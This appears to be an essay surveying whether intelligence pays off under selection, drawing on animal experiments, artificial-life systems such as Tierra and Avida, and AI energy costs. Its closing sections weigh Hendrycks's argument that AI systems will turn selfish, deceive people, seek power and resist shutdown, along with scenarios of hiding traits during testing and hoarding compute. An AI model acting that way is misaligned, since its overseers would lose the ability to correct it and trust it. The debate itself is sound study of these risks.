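The large system brings in 4E more and uses 5 more, so it has a larger net gain only if 4E is greater than 5, that is, if E is above 1.25. In general, extra intelligence is an advantage when the extra resources it captures exceed the extra resources needed to run it.

A bigger surplus doesn't always mean more copies, because an intelligent system may also take more resources to copy. If each copy of the small system takes 10 units and each copy of the large one takes 12, the large system multiplies faster only when E is above 2.4. If each copy of the large system needs 40% more than a copy of the small one, the large system never multiplies faster, however rich the environment.

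Crowding matters even more. If the supply of energy is fixed, E falls as the population grows, and by Tilman's R* rule the system that can survive at the lowest E wins. The large system breaks even at E = 0.43 and the small one at E = 0.1, so the large system could take an early lead at E = 2 and still die out. This is the strongest argument for the LessWrong commenter's claim about fixed supplies.

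The best argument for lumpenspace's view is that an intelligent system may find a supply that its rivals can't use. When E is 0.1, the large system is 4.6 units short of breaking even. A private source worth more than 4.6 units per round would let it survive at even lower levels of E and drive the small system out. But if the small system can use the new source too, as mice eat from farmers' grain stores without knowing how to farm, the discovery only makes the environment richer for everybody until the population catches up.

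### What brains cost

The human brain makes up about 2% of an adult's weight and uses about 20% of the body's energy at rest. Zimmer (2004), in *When It Pays To Be Dumb*, points out that an animal could use those calories to keep warm, build muscle or fight disease instead. A trait can vanish from a population if its disadvantages outweigh its benefits, and he sees no reason to treat intelligence differently from physical traits such as feathers or tentacles.

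Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues measured some of the drawbacks of larger brains in guppies in 2013. They bred some lines from the fish with the largest brains for their body size and others from the fish with the smallest. After two generations, brain size differed by about 9%. Large-brained females did better in a test of telling two symbols from four, though large-brained males didn't. The large-brained fish also had smaller guts, by about 20% in males and 8% in females, and they produced 19% fewer offspring in their first brood.

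All else being equal, large-brained guppies would have to be about 23% more likely to survive to breed to make up for their smaller broods. They have little opportunity to show better survival in a laboratory tank, where they are fed regularly and face no predators. When the researchers later released 4,800 guppies into artificial streams with predatory fish, large-brained females survived better than small-brained ones, but brain size made no difference to the survival of males.

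Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki bred fruit flies for their ability to learn. They let flies lay eggs on gels flavoured with orange or pineapple, one of which also contained bitter quinine. When they offered the gels again without the quinine, some flies remembered which flavour to avoid. After 20 generations of selection, most of the flies could learn the task in one go, according to a *New Scientist* article quoted on the economics website Econlib.

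In *A fitness cost of learning ability in Drosophila melanogaster* (2003), Mery and Kawecki found that larvae from the fast-learning populations competed less well than larvae from control populations. The contest didn't require learning, so the ability put the larvae at a disadvantage even when they weren't using it. A fly can't keep its learning ability switched off until it needs it, which weakens lumpenspace's answer, at least for animals.

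Mexican cavefish show how a species can lose energy-hungry nervous tissue that is no longer useful. The species has a sighted form in surface rivers and blind forms in dark caves. Damian Moran, Rowan Softley and Eric Warrant (2015) measured how much oxygen the fish's eyes and brain consume, and estimated that vision, including the part of the brain that processes it, uses 15% of the resting energy of a one-gram fish and 5% of that of an 8.5-gram fish. Vision is useless in the dark, so a fish without it has more energy for everything else. Energy may not be the whole explanation, since some of the genes that reduce the eyes also affect other traits, such as taste. Sight differs from intelligence, but both rely on nervous tissue that needs a constant supply of energy.

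In the guppy and fly experiments, people chose which animals bred, so we can't infer from the results how much intelligence selection would favour in the wild. The experiments do show that even small improvements in intelligence can have measurable drawbacks.

### Bacteria, ants and people

Another commenter under lumpenspace's essay pointed out that ants are hugely successful because they suit their environments. The commenter thought vast numbers of simple, fast-changing agents might outcompete very smart ones in a world where small agents could copy themselves using almost no resources and steal useful mechanisms from their competitors. Lumpenspace replied that ants aren't competing with us for control of the future, and that if they were, we could change their environment faster than they could adapt.

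Billions of years of selection have not replaced simple organisms with intelligent ones. Yinon Bar-On, Rob Phillips and Ron Milo estimated in *The biomass distribution on Earth* (2018) that bacteria contain about 70 billion tonnes of carbon and humans about 0.06 billion. Bacteria therefore outweigh us by more than a thousand to one, though most of them live deep underground and grow extremely slowly. According to a later estimate, all the world's ants weigh about a fifth as much as all humans.

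Humans look more successful when measured by their control of land and energy than by their biomass. Farming takes up nearly half of the world's habitable land. Bar-On and colleagues estimate that humans and their livestock together outweigh wild mammals by more than 20 to one. People also use roughly 20 times as much energy from fuels and electricity as from food. Biomass leaves out nearly all of that energy because it goes through engines, furnaces and power stations instead of bodies.

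Neither comparison fairly tests whether intelligence increases fitness, because fitness is relative to rivals, and bacteria living in rock a kilometre underground don't compete with us for anything. Other apes are a closer comparison. Chimpanzees have brains about a third the size of ours, and there are at most a few hundred thousand of them, compared with about eight billion humans.

Even that doesn't show that a large brain was enough by itself. People had brains about as large as ours for hundreds of thousands of years, yet the population was probably only a few million when farming began. It grew as people accumulated techniques that no individual could have invented alone. One participant in the LessWrong discussion suggested that this may be why large brains are so rare. An animal that can't learn much from others has to invent everything for itself, so it quickly runs out of discoveries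 useful enough to justify a bigger brain.

Controlling more energy doesn't guarantee more copies either. Birth rates in most rich countries are now too low to replace the population. Lumpenspace mentions birth control as evidence that intelligence can lead a species away from the goals evolution gave it. But if we define fitness by copying, birth control is also evidence that an intelligent species can capture an enormous amount of energy and use it for something other than making copies.

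### What raises or lowers the return

Change can make intelligence more valuable. Suppose a specialist with a fixed habit earns 10 units when conditions suit the habit and 2 when they don't, while a learner earns 8 in both cases after paying for its learning. If conditions suit the specialist 90% of the time, it averages 9.2 and beats the learner. If they suit it 60% of the time, it averages 6.8 and loses. The break-even point is 75%. (Because growth multiplies, bad rounds hurt the specialist more than these averages suggest.)

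Change can also be too fast for learning to be worthwhile, because conditions may shift again before the learner can use what it has learned. Aimee Dunlap and David Stephens tested this in 2009 by breeding fruit flies. They varied how often the better place to lay eggs changed between generations and how reliably a fly's own experience identified it. Learning evolved when the better place changed often but experience identified it reliably.

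Intelligence is more useful when there are new sources of energy to find. Cooking let our ancestors get more energy from the same food, and farming and coal later gave people energy they couldn't have obtained by gathering more efficiently. Each discovery could provide enough energy to justify a lot of thinking, but the next one might be harder to find or might not exist, so past gains are weak evidence about future ones.

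Competition with intelligent rivals can make intelligence worthwhile even if it creates no new resources. For example, two traders might compete for a prize of 10 units, where careful planning uses up 3 units. If neither plans, they split the prize and get 5 each. If only one plans, the planner takes the whole prize and is left with 7 after planning. If both plan, they split the prize and are left with 2 each. Planning is the better choice whatever the other trader does, so selection would favour it even though both traders end up with less than if neither had planned. The extra resources in the break-even condition can therefore come from a rival's share as well as from the environment.

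By contrast, greater intelligence adds little in a stable niche, where a small set of fixed responses already handles nearly everything an organism meets. A sea squirt larva, for example, has a simple brain that helps it swim and find somewhere to settle. After attaching itself to a rock, it no longer has to steer, and it breaks down most of its larval nervous system.

Easy copying can also put discoverers at a disadvantage. If a discovery is worth 10 units and takes 4 to make, the discoverer gains 6 overall, while someone who uses 0.5 units to copy it gains 9.5. The anthropologist Alan Rogers showed in 1988 that imitators don't necessarily take over, because as they become more common, more of them copy one another and their information goes out of date. In his model, the population settles at a mixture in which imitators do no better than discoverers.

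Even so, a population may need little original thought. Luke Rendell and colleagues (2010) reported a computer tournament in which 104 strategies competed in a changing environment by trying things themselves or copying others. The winner relied almost entirely on copying. This worked because the other strategies mostly performed the best behaviours they knew, so the winner could copy what they had learned without repeating their failed experiments.

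### An energy barrier for machines?

For machines, the running cost once looked to some researchers like a reason why very intelligent systems would never exist. Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, estimated how much power a system much more intelligent than humans would need. They multiplied four numbers:

**power needed = power of one brain × how much less efficient computers are × number of brains to match × margin of superiority**

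They took a human brain to use 12 watts. To compare brains with computers, they used the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain down to the details of its cells and molecules. Simulating 10 million neurons took about 270 kilowatts. Scaling this up to a human brain gives 2.7 gigawatts, about the output of two or three large nuclear reactors. The simulation also ran 30,000 times slower than a real brain. After adjusting for speed, Stiefel and Coggan concluded that brains are 2.7 × 10¹³ times more efficient than computers. (Their own human figures, 2.7 gigawatts against 12 watts, would give about a quarter of that.)

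They then assumed that a superintelligence would have to outperform all eight billion people by a factor of three, because a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. Such a system would need 7.8 × 10²⁴ watts, or about 2% of the Sun's total output. If it only had to outperform one person, it would need 9.7 × 10¹⁴ watts, roughly 800 times the generating capacity of the United States.

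Nearly all of this comes from the assumption that a machine must do as much computation as a detailed simulation of a brain. Simulating every cell in a person's brain during long division would take gigawatts, but a pocket calculator gets the answer with a tiny fraction of a watt. Stiefel and Coggan considered this objection and allowed that leaving out the biological detail might reduce the power needed by a factor of a thousand, but they thought the basic problem would remain. On their own figures, though, that reduction would bring the single-person estimate to just under the capacity of the American grid.

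Stiefel and Coggan also wrote that highly simplified artificial neurons would certainly not suffice. Large language models consist of such neurons and have since matched or beaten skilled people at many tasks. In July 2025, for example, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score. These results don't disprove the forecast about superintelligence, because Stiefel and Coggan don't count success in limited domains as human-level intelligence. But they undermine the calculation behind it, since the systems used far less computation than a detailed brain simulation would need.

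Google reported in August 2025 that the median text request to its Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours, about as much as a 12-watt brain uses in 72 seconds. Google said this was one thirty-third of the figure a year earlier. The figure excludes training and describes a typical short request, so a long chain of reasoning would use far more. Still, 0.24 watt-hours is about one 90-billionth of the energy in the 2023 estimate for simulating one second of human thought.

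Energy still matters for AI, but it has turned out to be something to weigh against returns, as it is for animals. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres of all kinds used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, and expected the total to rise. When computation gets cheaper, developers respond partly by using more of it.

### Cheap to run and easy to copy

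If running costs fall by the same proportion for every system, the more intelligent ones benefit most. Suppose both costs in the earlier example fall tenfold, to 0.1 for the small system and 0.6 for the large one. The large system then does better whenever E is above 0.125, instead of 1.25. But a much larger system that used to cost 60 now costs 6. If it gains 16E, it does better than the large system, which gains 14E, only when E is above 2.7. Cheaper computation raises the amount of intelligence that is worth its running cost, but does not remove the limit.

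A machine that many people use can also justify an investment in intelligence that one animal would never recover. A developer can train a model once and copy the file, whereas every child has to grow a brain and spend years learning. Suppose the large system takes 1,000 units more to train than the small one. At E = 2 it gains 3 units more per round, so a single copy would need over 333 rounds to recover the difference, while 1,000 copies would recover it in the first round.

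Easy copying also helps rivals. In distillation, developers train a small model on a large one's answers, which can give it much of the large model's ability at a fraction of the running cost. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a set of smaller models trained this way on the output of its reasoning model R1. If distillation turned the small system in the example from 10E − 1 into 13E − 1.5, the large one would need an E above 4.5 to stay ahead. The ant commenter's worry about agents that steal useful mechanisms is realistic in this respect, although somebody still has to build the large model first.

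Another difference is that an idle model takes up only disk space, whereas Mery and Kawecki's larvae were worse off for being able to learn even when they didn't use the ability. An operator can give routine requests to a small model and run a large one only for hard cases. Suppose 90 requests in 100 are easy, and the small model costs 1 unit per request and the large one 6. Using the large model for all 100 costs 600 units, while dividing the work costs 150, plus the cost of identifying the hard requests.

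## What evolved when molecules and programs were left to compete?

Since the 1960s, researchers have watched selection act on things much simpler than animals, first on molecules in test tubes and later on computer programs. These experiments can show what selection rewards more clearly than studies of guppies or fruit flies, because the experimenters decide which resources are scarce and how the molecules or programs can get more of them. In some experiments only copying mattered, while in others solving problems brought extra energy.

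### Spiegelman's RNA

A virus called Qβ infects bacteria. Its genes are a strand of RNA, a molecule similar to DNA, and an enzyme called replicase copies the strand. In nature, the strand has to carry instructions for making replicase and the virus's protein coat. In *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967) removed that requirement by putting the RNA in a test tube with ready-made replicase and the building blocks of RNA. They let it multiply for 20 minutes, then moved a small amount into a fresh tube. They repeated this more than 70 times, gradually shortening the interval to five minutes.

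Each fresh tube contained new enzyme and materials, so time was the molecules' main constraint. Shorter strands take less time to copy, so any strand that lost a stretch it no longer needed had an advantage. By the 74th transfer, the molecules were 83% shorter than the originals.

After the fourth transfer, the tubes also stopped producing RNA that could start a viral infection. The final molecule could not have spread in nature, but in the test tube it multiplied 15 times as fast as its ancestor. A factor of about six came from being only 17% as long. The remaining factor of 2.6 came from producing RNA faster overall, which Mills and colleagues took as a sign that the molecule had also become better at interacting with the enzyme.

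The RNA could shrink only so far, because replicase copies only strands it recognises. Random fragments of the original RNA were also short, but they couldn't complete the copying process.

### Tierra

The biologist Thomas Ray let computer programs compete in a similar way, but gave them much more freedom to interfere with one another. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, a simulated computer whose programs copy themselves and compete for processor time and memory. Ray treated processor time as equivalent to energy, and memory as equivalent to space. When the 60,000-instruction memory was about 80% full, a routine called the "reaper" began deleting programs, starting with those that were old or had made many errors. Random changes to the code made the programs vary.

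Ray began with a single 80-instruction program that did nothing except copy itself. It found its own beginning and end, reserved enough memory for a copy, and copied its instructions one at a time. The first copy took 839 processor steps. About 375 such programs soon filled the available memory.

Parasites usually appeared within the first few million steps. Programs in Tierra mark places in their code with short patterns, and one small mutation could turn the pattern marking the start of the copying routine into the one marking the end of the program. A program with this mutation miscalculated its length as 45 instructions and copied only those, leaving out the copying routine.

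The resulting short program couldn't copy itself alone. But Tierra let programs run one another's code, though not overwrite it, so the short program could use the copying routine of a full-length neighbour. This parasite did its host no direct harm, but it had less code to copy and competed with the host for memory. When hosts became rare, most parasites could not find a copying routine within reach. Their failed searches counted as errors, so the reaper deleted these parasites, and the hosts recovered. With mutation switched off, the two populations rose and fell in cycles.

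When mutation was turned on, hosts and parasites entered an arms race. Some hosts of 79 instructions were resistant to the 45-instruction parasite, but a 51-instruction parasite later got around their resistance. Other hosts became "hyper-parasites". When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying code, the hyper-parasite took over the parasite's processor and used it to copy itself, which eventually drove the parasites to extinction.

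That left a population of close relatives, in which cooperation evolved. Programs of 61 instructions could copy themselves only beside similar programs, because neighbours had to pass control of the processor back to one another. This let them work with less code. Cheating programs of 27 instructions then got between cooperating neighbours and took control of the processor as it was passed.

Ray had not designed any of these relationships. He had rewarded only copying, yet much of what evolved was a way to exploit other programs or resist being exploited.

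Programs that could copy themselves without help also became smaller. The smallest that Ray (1995) reports in *Evolutionary Optimization* had 22 instructions and needed 146 steps to copy itself, compared with the ancestor's 839. In other runs, programs shrank only to 27 or 30 instructions, however long the run continued. A shorter program was possible, but evolution couldn't easily reach it from there.

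### Small, fast or efficient?

The smallest program was not always the fastest to copy itself or the most efficient. Tierra's ancestor copied one instruction, checked whether it had finished, and jumped back to copy the next. Some descendants copied two or three instructions before each jump, which made the copying code longer but saved steps. Programmers call this trick "unrolling the loop".

Ray (1996) gives the sizes of four programs and the number of steps each needs per byte copied. The table's other columns, calculated from those figures, show how many copies each program could make if it received 10,000 steps, and how many if it received 100 steps per byte of its length.

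| Size (bytes) | Steps per byte copied | Steps per copy | Copies with equal time | Copies with time in proportion to size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82 (ancestor) | 8.39 | 688 | 15 | 12 |
| 23 | 4.96 | 114 | 88 | 20 |
| 26 | 3.73 | 97 | 103 | 27 |
| 43 | 3.33 | 143 | 70 | 30 |

With equal time, the 26-byte program multiplies fastest. With time in proportion to size, the 43-byte program does, because it uses the fewest steps per byte. The 23-byte program is the smallest but wins under neither rule. (These sums leave out deaths, parasites and competition for memory.)

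Selection for copying doesn't always make things smaller. In Tierra, the effect on program size depended on how Ray divided processor time. Equal turns favoured small programs. Allocating time in proportion to size removed that advantage. In long runs under the proportional rule, programs stayed at around 80 instructions for at least 178 million steps. Then, within one or two million steps, programs of roughly 400 to 800 instructions took over. When Ray gave large programs more than a proportional share, one run produced programs of more than 23,000 instructions.

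In another run, efficiency and resource capture evolved in the same program. Ray (1995), in *an intricate adaptation*, found that after fifteen billion steps a descendant copied three instructions per loop. This improved energy efficiency by cutting the steps needed to copy each instruction from ten to six. The program was 36 instructions long but reserved 72 spaces of memory for each copy. Since processor time depended on the space a program occupied, the unused half doubled the program's share purely through resource capture.

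The program was also more intricate than its ancestor, despite being less than half as long (Ray, 1995, *Increasing Complexity*), so length is a poor measure of complexity.

### Avida

In Tierra, solving a problem benefited a program only if the solution helped it copy itself. Avida, a later system, could also reward programs for other work. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) describes experiments in Avida. Each run started with 3,600 identical programs, each 50 instructions long, that could only copy themselves. Space was limited, so each new program replaced either its parent or a neighbour.

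Processor time again served as energy. Programs received it in proportion to their length, so length alone was not a disadvantage. They could get more by reading strings of 32 binary digits and writing the correct result of a logical operation on them. The researchers rewarded nine operations. The two easiest each doubled a program's processor time, while the hardest, EQU (short for "equals"), multiplied it by 32. EQU compares two strings and writes a 1 wherever they match and a 0 wherever they differ.

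The rewards also multiplied together, so a program that performed all nine operations received 2²⁵, or about 34 million, times as much processor time as one of the same length that performed none.

| What earned extra processor time | Runs in which EQU evolved |
|---|---|
| All nine operations | 23 of 50 (46%) |
| EQU and all but one or two of the simpler operations | 124 of 360 (34%) |
| EQU alone | 0 of 50 |

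The gap between 46% and 34% could be due to chance. The runs in the middle row covered every way of withholding the reward for one or two simpler operations, and EQU evolved at least once in each case, so no particular reward was essential. But EQU never evolved when none of the simpler operations was rewarded.

EQU is very hard to find by chance. Avida's only built-in logical instruction is NAND, which gives a 0 when both inputs are 1 and a 1 otherwise. To perform EQU, a program has to combine at least five NANDs with instructions for reading, storing and writing the strings. The shortest such program the researchers could write had 19 instructions. There are 26 kinds of instruction, so there are about 5.6 × 10⁷⁰ possible programs of 50 instructions, but each population produced only tens of millions of variants.

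Rewarding simpler operations keeps the parts of a solution in the population until they can be combined. Suppose an operation needs two mutations, each of which occurs in one copy out of 10,000. Both will occur together in about one copy out of 100 million. A population of 3,600 that copies itself once per generation would take about 28,000 generations to produce that copy, longer than the roughly 16,000 generations the Avida runs lasted. If the first mutation brings a reward, however, it can spread to the whole population, and the second should then appear within about three generations. A useless first mutation might also survive by chance, which would shorten the 28,000 generations, but EQU usually needed far more than two changes.

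In one population that Lenski and colleagues traced in detail, EQU appeared after 111 steps of mutation, in a program of 60 instructions. Removing any one of 35 of those instructions would have destroyed EQU, and 22 of the 35 also served simpler operations. The mutation just before EQU appeared destroyed the program's ability to perform NAND and cut its fitness by more than half. EQU depended on that mutation, though only two programs carried it.

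In the runs that rewarded only EQU, programs tended to be smaller and to reproduce faster. Those populations produced about 21.5 million variants on average, compared with 12.2 million in the runs that rewarded every operation. None of them evolved EQU, and even a large reward has no effect on selection until some variant earns it.

The Avida researchers chose a complex operation that could be built from useful simpler ones, which some readers might think biased the experiment. The researchers reply that Darwin's theory requires exactly such intermediate steps, and this is convincing as a defence of Darwin. It doesn't tell us how often other environments reward intermediate steps, or whether they do so as generously. Avida shows that selection can build complex problem-solving when the rewards outweigh the disadvantages, but the researchers set those rewards themselves.

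### Self-copying programs from random code

Ray and the Avida team wrote their first self-copying programs by hand, whereas *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) started from random code. Each run started with 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes, in a language where only 10 of the 256 possible bytes are instructions. The computer repeatedly joined two programs, ran the combined code and separated them again. While running, the code could overwrite either program.

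The experiment neither scored the programs nor rewarded them for copying themselves. Space was scarce, though, because the number of programs was fixed and a program could multiply only by overwriting others. Stable self-copying programs appeared within 16,000 rounds in 40% of 1,000 runs. One copied itself in reverse, which worked because its code was the same forwards and backwards.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues found that self-copiers arose mainly because programs rewrote themselves and one another, and could arise even with random mutation switched off. But the computer scientist John Koza found self-copying programs by random search, according to *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025). *BFF* (2026), a later paper about the system Agüera y Arcas and colleagues studied, credits Vassilis Papadopoulos with raising the issue that randomness finds self-copiers quickly.

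Whether self-copiers appear also depends on the programming language. None appeared in SUBLEQ, a very simple language in which the shortest handwritten self-copier is much longer than those that arose in other languages.

The researchers also reported that complexity increased when self-copiers took over. They measured complexity by looking for relationships between characters across the whole collection of programs, so many copies of one program can produce a high score, whether or not that program can solve any problems.

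In earlier systems, extremely simple self-copiers often won. Walter Fontana's programs were mathematical functions that took one another as inputs. The whole population often turned into the identity function, which returns whatever it receives and so copies itself when given itself. In another system, Coreworld, self-copiers of just two instructions often took over. When researchers added a more complex self-copier, it didn't spread, and copying errors eventually wiped it out.

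### Core War with language models

Random mutation is a poor way to improve a program, since most changes break it. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) at MIT and the company Sakana AI used a large language model to write the changes instead. They applied this method to Core War, a 1984 game in which programs called warriors share a simulated computer, typically with 8,000 memory cells. Warriors can copy themselves or overwrite their opponents' code, and the last one running wins.

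The language model received a short manual for the game and instructions to write or improve a warrior. An algorithm tested the warriors and kept the best of each type, so that one early success didn't crowd out other approaches. New warriors competed against a single opponent in the first round, but had to beat all the previous winners in every later round.

After one round, the winners were specialists. A typical warrior beat only about 28% of 294 programs written by people, although together the warriors from different runs beat or drew with 283 of them. With more rounds, warriors got better at beating human programs they had not met during evolution. Warriors from separate runs also began to behave more alike, which suggests that facing many opponents favoured a general-purpose strategy.

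This experiment comes closest of them all to selecting for intelligence, since it favoured success against unfamiliar opponents. But the warriors were fixed programs, and the search for better ones relied on a language model whose energy use didn't affect which warriors survived. The experiment therefore can't show whether more general warriors would be worth the energy needed to find them.

### How far does the pattern hold?

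Spiegelman's RNA and Avida suggest that small, fast variants spread when only copying counts, and that complexity spreads when solving problems brings in energy. But in Tierra, where only copying counted too, programs evolved unrolled loops and elaborate defences because these helped them copy themselves. Large programs took over in some runs once they received processor time in proportion to their size.

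The computer scientist Lance Williams found another exception when he evolved a self-copying program that was both more complex and more efficient than its ancestor. His programs compile their own source code, translating it into a form the computer can run, instead of copying themselves directly. He argues that programs that copy themselves directly had evolved only "degenerate" ways of doing so.

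The Avida results qualify the second half of the pattern. In the 50 runs that rewarded only EQU, performing it would have brought in a great deal of energy, but no population evolved it. Complexity spreads when it is rewarded and evolution can reach it through intermediate steps that survive.

Copying errors also limit how large a program can become. In Tierra, an error typically occurred once in every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. At those rates, an 80-instruction program copies itself perfectly more than 90% of the time, but a 1,000-instruction program only about 37% to 67% of the time. Two of Ray's communities died out soon after their most common programs grew from around 400 instructions to between 700 and 1,400. Ray suspected that too few copies still worked.

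Complexity is also different from intelligence. A program that has evolved EQU compares any two strings correctly, but it can't work out how to perform a new, tenth operation. Its descendants might acquire that operation through mutation and selection. Avida's programs therefore don't show that competition favours the ability to solve new problems.

### What carries over to AI systems

AI developers can plan ahead and work for years on an ability that earns nothing until it is finished. Avida's failure to evolve EQU without rewards for intermediate steps therefore doesn't mean that AI developers would fail in the same way. Even in Core War, a language model can propose useful changes instead of relying on random mutation to find them. Developers still have to pay for unfinished work, but they can raise money from investors, an option Avida programs didn't have.

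A person can also use language to change an AI model's behaviour within a single conversation, but a Tierra program could improve its copying method only by producing mutated descendants. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) notes that the self-copiers that arose from random code depended on a fixed interpreter, the software that runs their instructions. They couldn't redesign it, whereas people and AI systems can write new software and change the tools they use.

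AI systems also have owners, who pay for computing power and can delete a system they don't want. An owner who noticed a program reserving twice the memory it needed could change the rule or remove the program. Tierra was uncontrolled selection inside a closed simulation. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* contrasts it with the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents rewrite themselves but human-designed tests largely decide which ones have descendants.

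Selection can still favour traits that the owner didn't intend to reward. Spiegelman's RNA lost its ability to infect bacteria because infection no longer helped it to multiply. Similarly, if a developer repeatedly compressed models and kept whichever answered test questions with the least computation, abilities missing from the test could disappear. Suppose a company gave each AI agent computing power according to how much it had reserved, and copied the agents that completed the most tasks. Agents that reserved more than they needed could then spread, as the 36-instruction program did in Tierra.

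## Is AI development closer to breeding or to natural selection?

An owner who can delete a program that uses too many resources has power much like that of a farmer choosing which cattle to breed. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, expects competition to weaken that power until AI development is closer to natural selection. His critics think it resembles breeding and could continue to. The answer affects which traits we should expect to spread, because a farmer may breed gentle bulls even though wild bulls win mates by fighting.

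### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks argued in 2023 that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish. His reasoning has four steps:

1. AI systems will meet Lewontin's three conditions, so selection will act on them.
2. Competition between companies and between countries will weaken people's control over which systems spread, so natural selection may come to dominate.
3. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour.
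4. The AI systems that spread furthest will therefore tend to be selfish.

Hendrycks's critics mostly accept that AI systems can meet Lewontin's conditions. To explain how people might lose control, Hendrycks imagines a company that lets an AI system run its advertising. After a year without mistakes, the company stops checking the system's work. Later it gives the system vaguer instructions, a bank account and the power to hire and fire. Rivals that still check every decision are slower and lose business.

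He also sees a long trend in this direction. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed rules that its engineers could read. AlphaZero, a later system that taught itself by playing millions of games, was more capable but much harder to inspect. Large language models then developed abilities that nobody had planned, and within days of ChatGPT's release users had found ways around its safeguards. These examples show that developers will give up some understanding of their systems in return for better performance, but not that the systems became more selfish.

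The claim about selfishness is based on animal behaviour. A male lion often kills cubs fathered by a rival, because their mother will then mate again sooner. A gene that made lions care for all cubs would spread less than one that didn't. Animals also help relatives and others who may return the favour, but Hendrycks doubts that either tendency would protect people from far more capable AI systems.

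He expects similar pressures on AI agents. An agent that follows the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that never breaks it, so it will sometimes do better. Likewise, a company is more likely to keep a system that has become part of its daily operations than one that is easy to switch off, even if nobody intended to reward systems for being hard to remove.

Hendrycks calls behaviour "selfish" if it helps a system spread, often at others' expense, whether or not the system intends this. He writes that an AI that takes over a task and leaves someone jobless is often selfish in this sense. A system that does exactly what its buyer wants could therefore be selfish. This broad definition makes his conclusion easier to reach but less alarming. He also predicts that AI systems will deceive people and seek power, a more alarming claim that needs more evidence.

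Hendrycks proposes three types of intervention. Developers could design the motivations of AI agents more carefully. They could also build constraints into the agents and inspect their internal workings, since he thinks that no choice of objective can eliminate all deception. Finally, institutions could encourage cooperation through regulation or through an "AI Leviathan", a group of AI systems that would restrain selfish ones. He adds that unprecedented global coordination could prevent the competition that natural selection depends on.

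### Degrees of Darwinism

Boudry and Friederich object that the meaning of "natural selection" changes partway through this argument. At the first step, the term covers any process that meets Lewontin's conditions, including a farmer's choice of which cattle to breed. But they argue that selection reliably produces selfishness only when it is blind, meaning no intelligent agent is choosing. Hendrycks says in an appendix that the difference between natural and artificial selection has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that both meet Lewontin's conditions, but reply that the difference is crucial for predicting which traits will spread.

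They replace a yes-or-no test with a framework that the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith published in 2009. He places populations in a "Darwinian space", whose dimensions include how faithfully offspring copy their parents, how much success depends on an individual's own traits rather than luck, and whether small changes in design tend to cause small changes in fitness. A population can be strongly Darwinian on one dimension and weakly so on another. Most computer viruses, for example, multiply at different rates but don't mutate, so they are only a marginal case of a Darwinian population.

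Boudry and Friederich consider AI development a marginal case too. Developers borrow ideas from rivals, which mixes the lines of descent, and they sometimes redesign a system from scratch instead of making small changes. Most importantly, they have foresight. An aircraft engineer can use physics to rule out a bad wing without building it, whereas in nature a bad design has to fail before it is eliminated. People can use foresight both to create variants and to choose between them. Boudry and Friederich think choosing matters more, because a breeder can get what they want even from random mutations.

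Borrowing seems a weaker reason for reassurance. Bacteria also acquire genes from unrelated lineages, which helps them become resistant to antibiotics. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* suggests that AI systems could similarly find and incorporate code that helps them survive. Borrowing makes a family tree harder to draw, but it can help a harmful trait spread.

### What domestication selects for

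Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. Boudry and Friederich point out that people have bred many dogs to be meek and obedient, often by killing aggressive ones or preventing them from breeding. Competition to reproduce was severe, but it favoured traits that were almost the opposite of selfish.

A Soviet experiment shows how quickly this can happen. In 1959, the geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes from fur farms, choosing those least afraid of people and least aggressive towards them. By the tenth generation, 18% of the pups sought human contact, and by the twentieth, 35% did.

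Boudry and Friederich think AI systems are still domesticated. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild, and developers have reasons to weed out systems that seem deceptive or power-seeking. But domesticated systems can still be dangerous. Some breeders want vicious dogs, and an army could select AI systems for their ability to kill.

Hendrycks can reply that, by the second step of his argument, competition makes breeding more like blind selection. If competition forces developers to choose whatever sells, their wish for a safe system may have little effect. Boudry and Friederich answer that competition has made some dangerous technologies safer. Airlines lose customers after accidents, so they compete on safety. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures and contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also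 became safer over several decades, despite early predictions that competing companies would neglect safety.

In both industries, regulators were strict and the public could see the worst failures. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI has many more uses than a reactor and that its inner workings are harder to understand. They reply that breeders managed for thousands of years without knowing about DNA. But those breeders sometimes made serious mistakes, and Boudry and Friederich themselves mention potato varieties that turned out to be poisonous.

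Unlike a potato, an intelligent AI system might recognise that it is being tested and hide traits that would lead developers to reject it. Boudry and Friederich object that a system must already be selfish to hide its selfishness, so deception can't explain how selfishness evolved. That is right, but selfishness doesn't have to originate in selection. A system might resist being switched off because it couldn't finish its task if it were off, an idea known as instrumental convergence. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), a magazine version of an essay by Boudry, calls the assumptions behind this idea contested. But if a system acquired such a trait during training and concealed it, developers could spread the trait by copying the system.

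Boudry and Friederich accept part of Hendrycks's conclusion. They would expect drives for self-preservation and dominance to emerge if AI systems copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing time and money over many generations. They illustrate this with the computer scientist Pedro Domingos's "Robotic Park", a walled factory where robots fight for control of the machines that make more robots. They also accept that someone could release such systems by accident or set up a contest like Robotic Park on purpose.

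### Can breeders stay in control?

Müller and colleagues call an AI system "evolvable" if its components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. They agree with Boudry and Friederich that it matters who controls copying, but they are less confident that people can keep AI in the breeder scenario and out of the uncontrolled ecosystem scenario.

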